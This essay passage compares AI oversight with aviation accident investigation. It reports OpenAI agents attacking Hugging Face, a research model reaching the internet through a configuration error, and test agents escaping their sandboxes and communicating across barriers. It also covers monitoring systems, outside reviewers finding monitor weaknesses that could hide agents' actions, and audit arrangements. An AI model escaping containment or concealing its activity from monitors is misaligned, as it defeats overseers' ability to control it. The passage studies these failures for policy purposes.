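The nearest counterpart to the minister's power over certificates is the European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it has had since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and, if the company refuses, fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market,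 so it is doubtful whether the Commission could have ordered OpenAI to stop training the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires government approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. China requires providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment first, though the assessment deals mainly with content. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, but *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as voluntary.

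### Starting again before the cause is known

In August, OpenAI set itself conditions, under which software that runs model-written code now needs stronger isolation and networks must be built so that one break-in does not open the way to the internet. Monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these report that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

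The company later said it had restarted its largest run on 28 August, two days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the July attack. The reports disagreed about why the agents had done it.

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. OpenAI repaired the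 flaws and told the makers of the affected software about them.

| | Comets, 23 March 1954 | OpenAI's training, 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stop | ten weeks | 11 days |
| What was known | No cause; most of the wreckage was still on the seabed | How the model got out, but not fully why models try to |
| What changed | Modifications against every cause the committee had imagined | Software patches, tighter networks, better monitoring and shutdown |
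| How the changes were tested | Inspections and flight tests | AI agents attacking the new defences |
| Who decided | The minister, advised by two boards | OpenAI |
| When the public heard | At the time | About three weeks later |

OpenAI knew more in October than the minister had in March 1954. It knew the route the model had taken, and it had agents searching for others, so it didn't have to rely on imagination to find them. To do the same, the Abell Committee would have had to pressurise a cabin in a tank until something broke.

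OpenAI wrote that its search found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit may remain, and a more capable model may find them easier. The repairs dealt mostly with containment. OpenAI had said in August that it was changing its training to discourage models from exploiting flaws in their scoring and oversight, but a model tried to get out a month later. It is unclear how much of the new training that model had received.

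Regulators have sometimes been right to let an aircraft fly again before the cause of its failures was known. The FAA let the Boeing 787 return in April 2013, before investigators could explain the battery failures described earlier. Boeing had put each battery in a steel enclosure that vented overboard, so that a battery fire could not endanger the aircraft, whatever had started it. In January 2014 a cell failed in a parked 787 at Tokyo, and the new design confined the damage. The Comet's modifications, by contrast, each protected against one suspected cause, and none would have helped if the cabin burst. OpenAI's isolation is meant to work like the steel enclosure, but OpenAI's agents, unlike a battery, can look for ways out, and they found several.

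Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune reports that anyone outside OpenAI approved the restart. BOAC had asked the minister for approval, though his advisers relied largely on the manufacturer and the airline. An outside decision on AI training would be worth more than the minister's only if the people making it could examine the evidence themselves.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had recently looked at some of that evidence. From 21 July to 11 August, each had one researcher inside OpenAI examining its system for monitoring agents. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, and used company devices that stayed in the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, at least one of which could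 have hidden agents' actions from the monitors. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, so when training resumed on 1 October, people did not yet know that outsiders had found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it removed, though they expected later reviews to be more open. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

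In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four participants: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months inside the company. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, including how well the tests capture deception and reward hacking. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that METR will study the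 company's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms are better than those of the summer review. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it, though Apollo can say if OpenAI declines to do so.

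Critics argue that this falls short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, praises the choice of assessors but says they have less access than Altman had pledged. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

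The rule on employees differs most from aviation practice. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A pilot can report to NASA without the airline knowing. Employees may be the most likely to notice a problem early, as some of OpenAI's did in May, and this rule could discourage them from speaking. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people not on the list.

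### The White House accord and the question of blame

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of oversight: companies will monitor their models during training and use, an internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will assess both, and an independent committee of the board will review the audits and make sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

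The first three layers resemble the system Cohen approved, in which the maker inspected its own product and another party checked the maker's inspectors. But the Air Registration Board could recommend that the minister refuse a certificate, while an AI auditor can only report to the company's board. Aviation's system can also fail. The FAA let Boeing employees approve parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf, and a congressional investigation in 2020 found that this had created conflicts of interest.

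By early December the accord still consisted mostly of deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. OpenAI says that its four assessors also support its commitments under the accord. If they serve as its outside auditors, OpenAI will have agreed the scope of the audit with people it chose. Companies have a similar advantage when they choose their financial auditors, but those auditors work to legal standards that do not yet exist for AI.

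Authorities that can compel evidence are mostly looking for wrongdoing. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control. These cases may reveal facts that no invited assessor would see, but they also give companies a reason to write less down and to have lawyers check what staff say. To avoid this in aviation, Annex 13 separates safety investigations from inquiries into blame. AI has no investigator who can demand evidence solely to prevent the next accident.

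### Can AI build this faster than aviation did?

There are reasons to think AI could develop comparable arrangements quickly. The RAE began testing a whole Comet within two months of the Naples crash, and Cohen reported eight months later. The American nuclear industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Outside investigators reported on the Hugging Face attack in about six weeks, and four months after the attack OpenAI had agreements with four outside groups. AI companies can also copy arrangements that aviation had to invent, and their stored records already serve some of the purposes of flight recorders. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

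The objection to applying this approach to AI is that the aviation industry could survive its accidents and learn from them. Airline crashes killed more than a thousand people in a typical year in the 1970s, and investigators used their findings to write rules that made later flights safer. An inquiry would be useless after the kind of irreversible failure that Yudkowsky fears. Even after smaller failures, investigators may fall behind AI development. An inquiry as quick as Cohen's would report ten months after the accident, and OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in less time than that.

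Confidential reporting answers part of this objection, because it collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. AI already produces many of these, including the 44 incidents in METR's Frontier Risk Report. A shared scheme would let one company learn from another's near miss, as TWA's pilots could have learned from the United crew, who knew afterwards that they had nearly hit the ground. It would also cost far less than monitoring. It would be less useful against a model that behaves well until it can do serious harm, because there might be no near miss to report.
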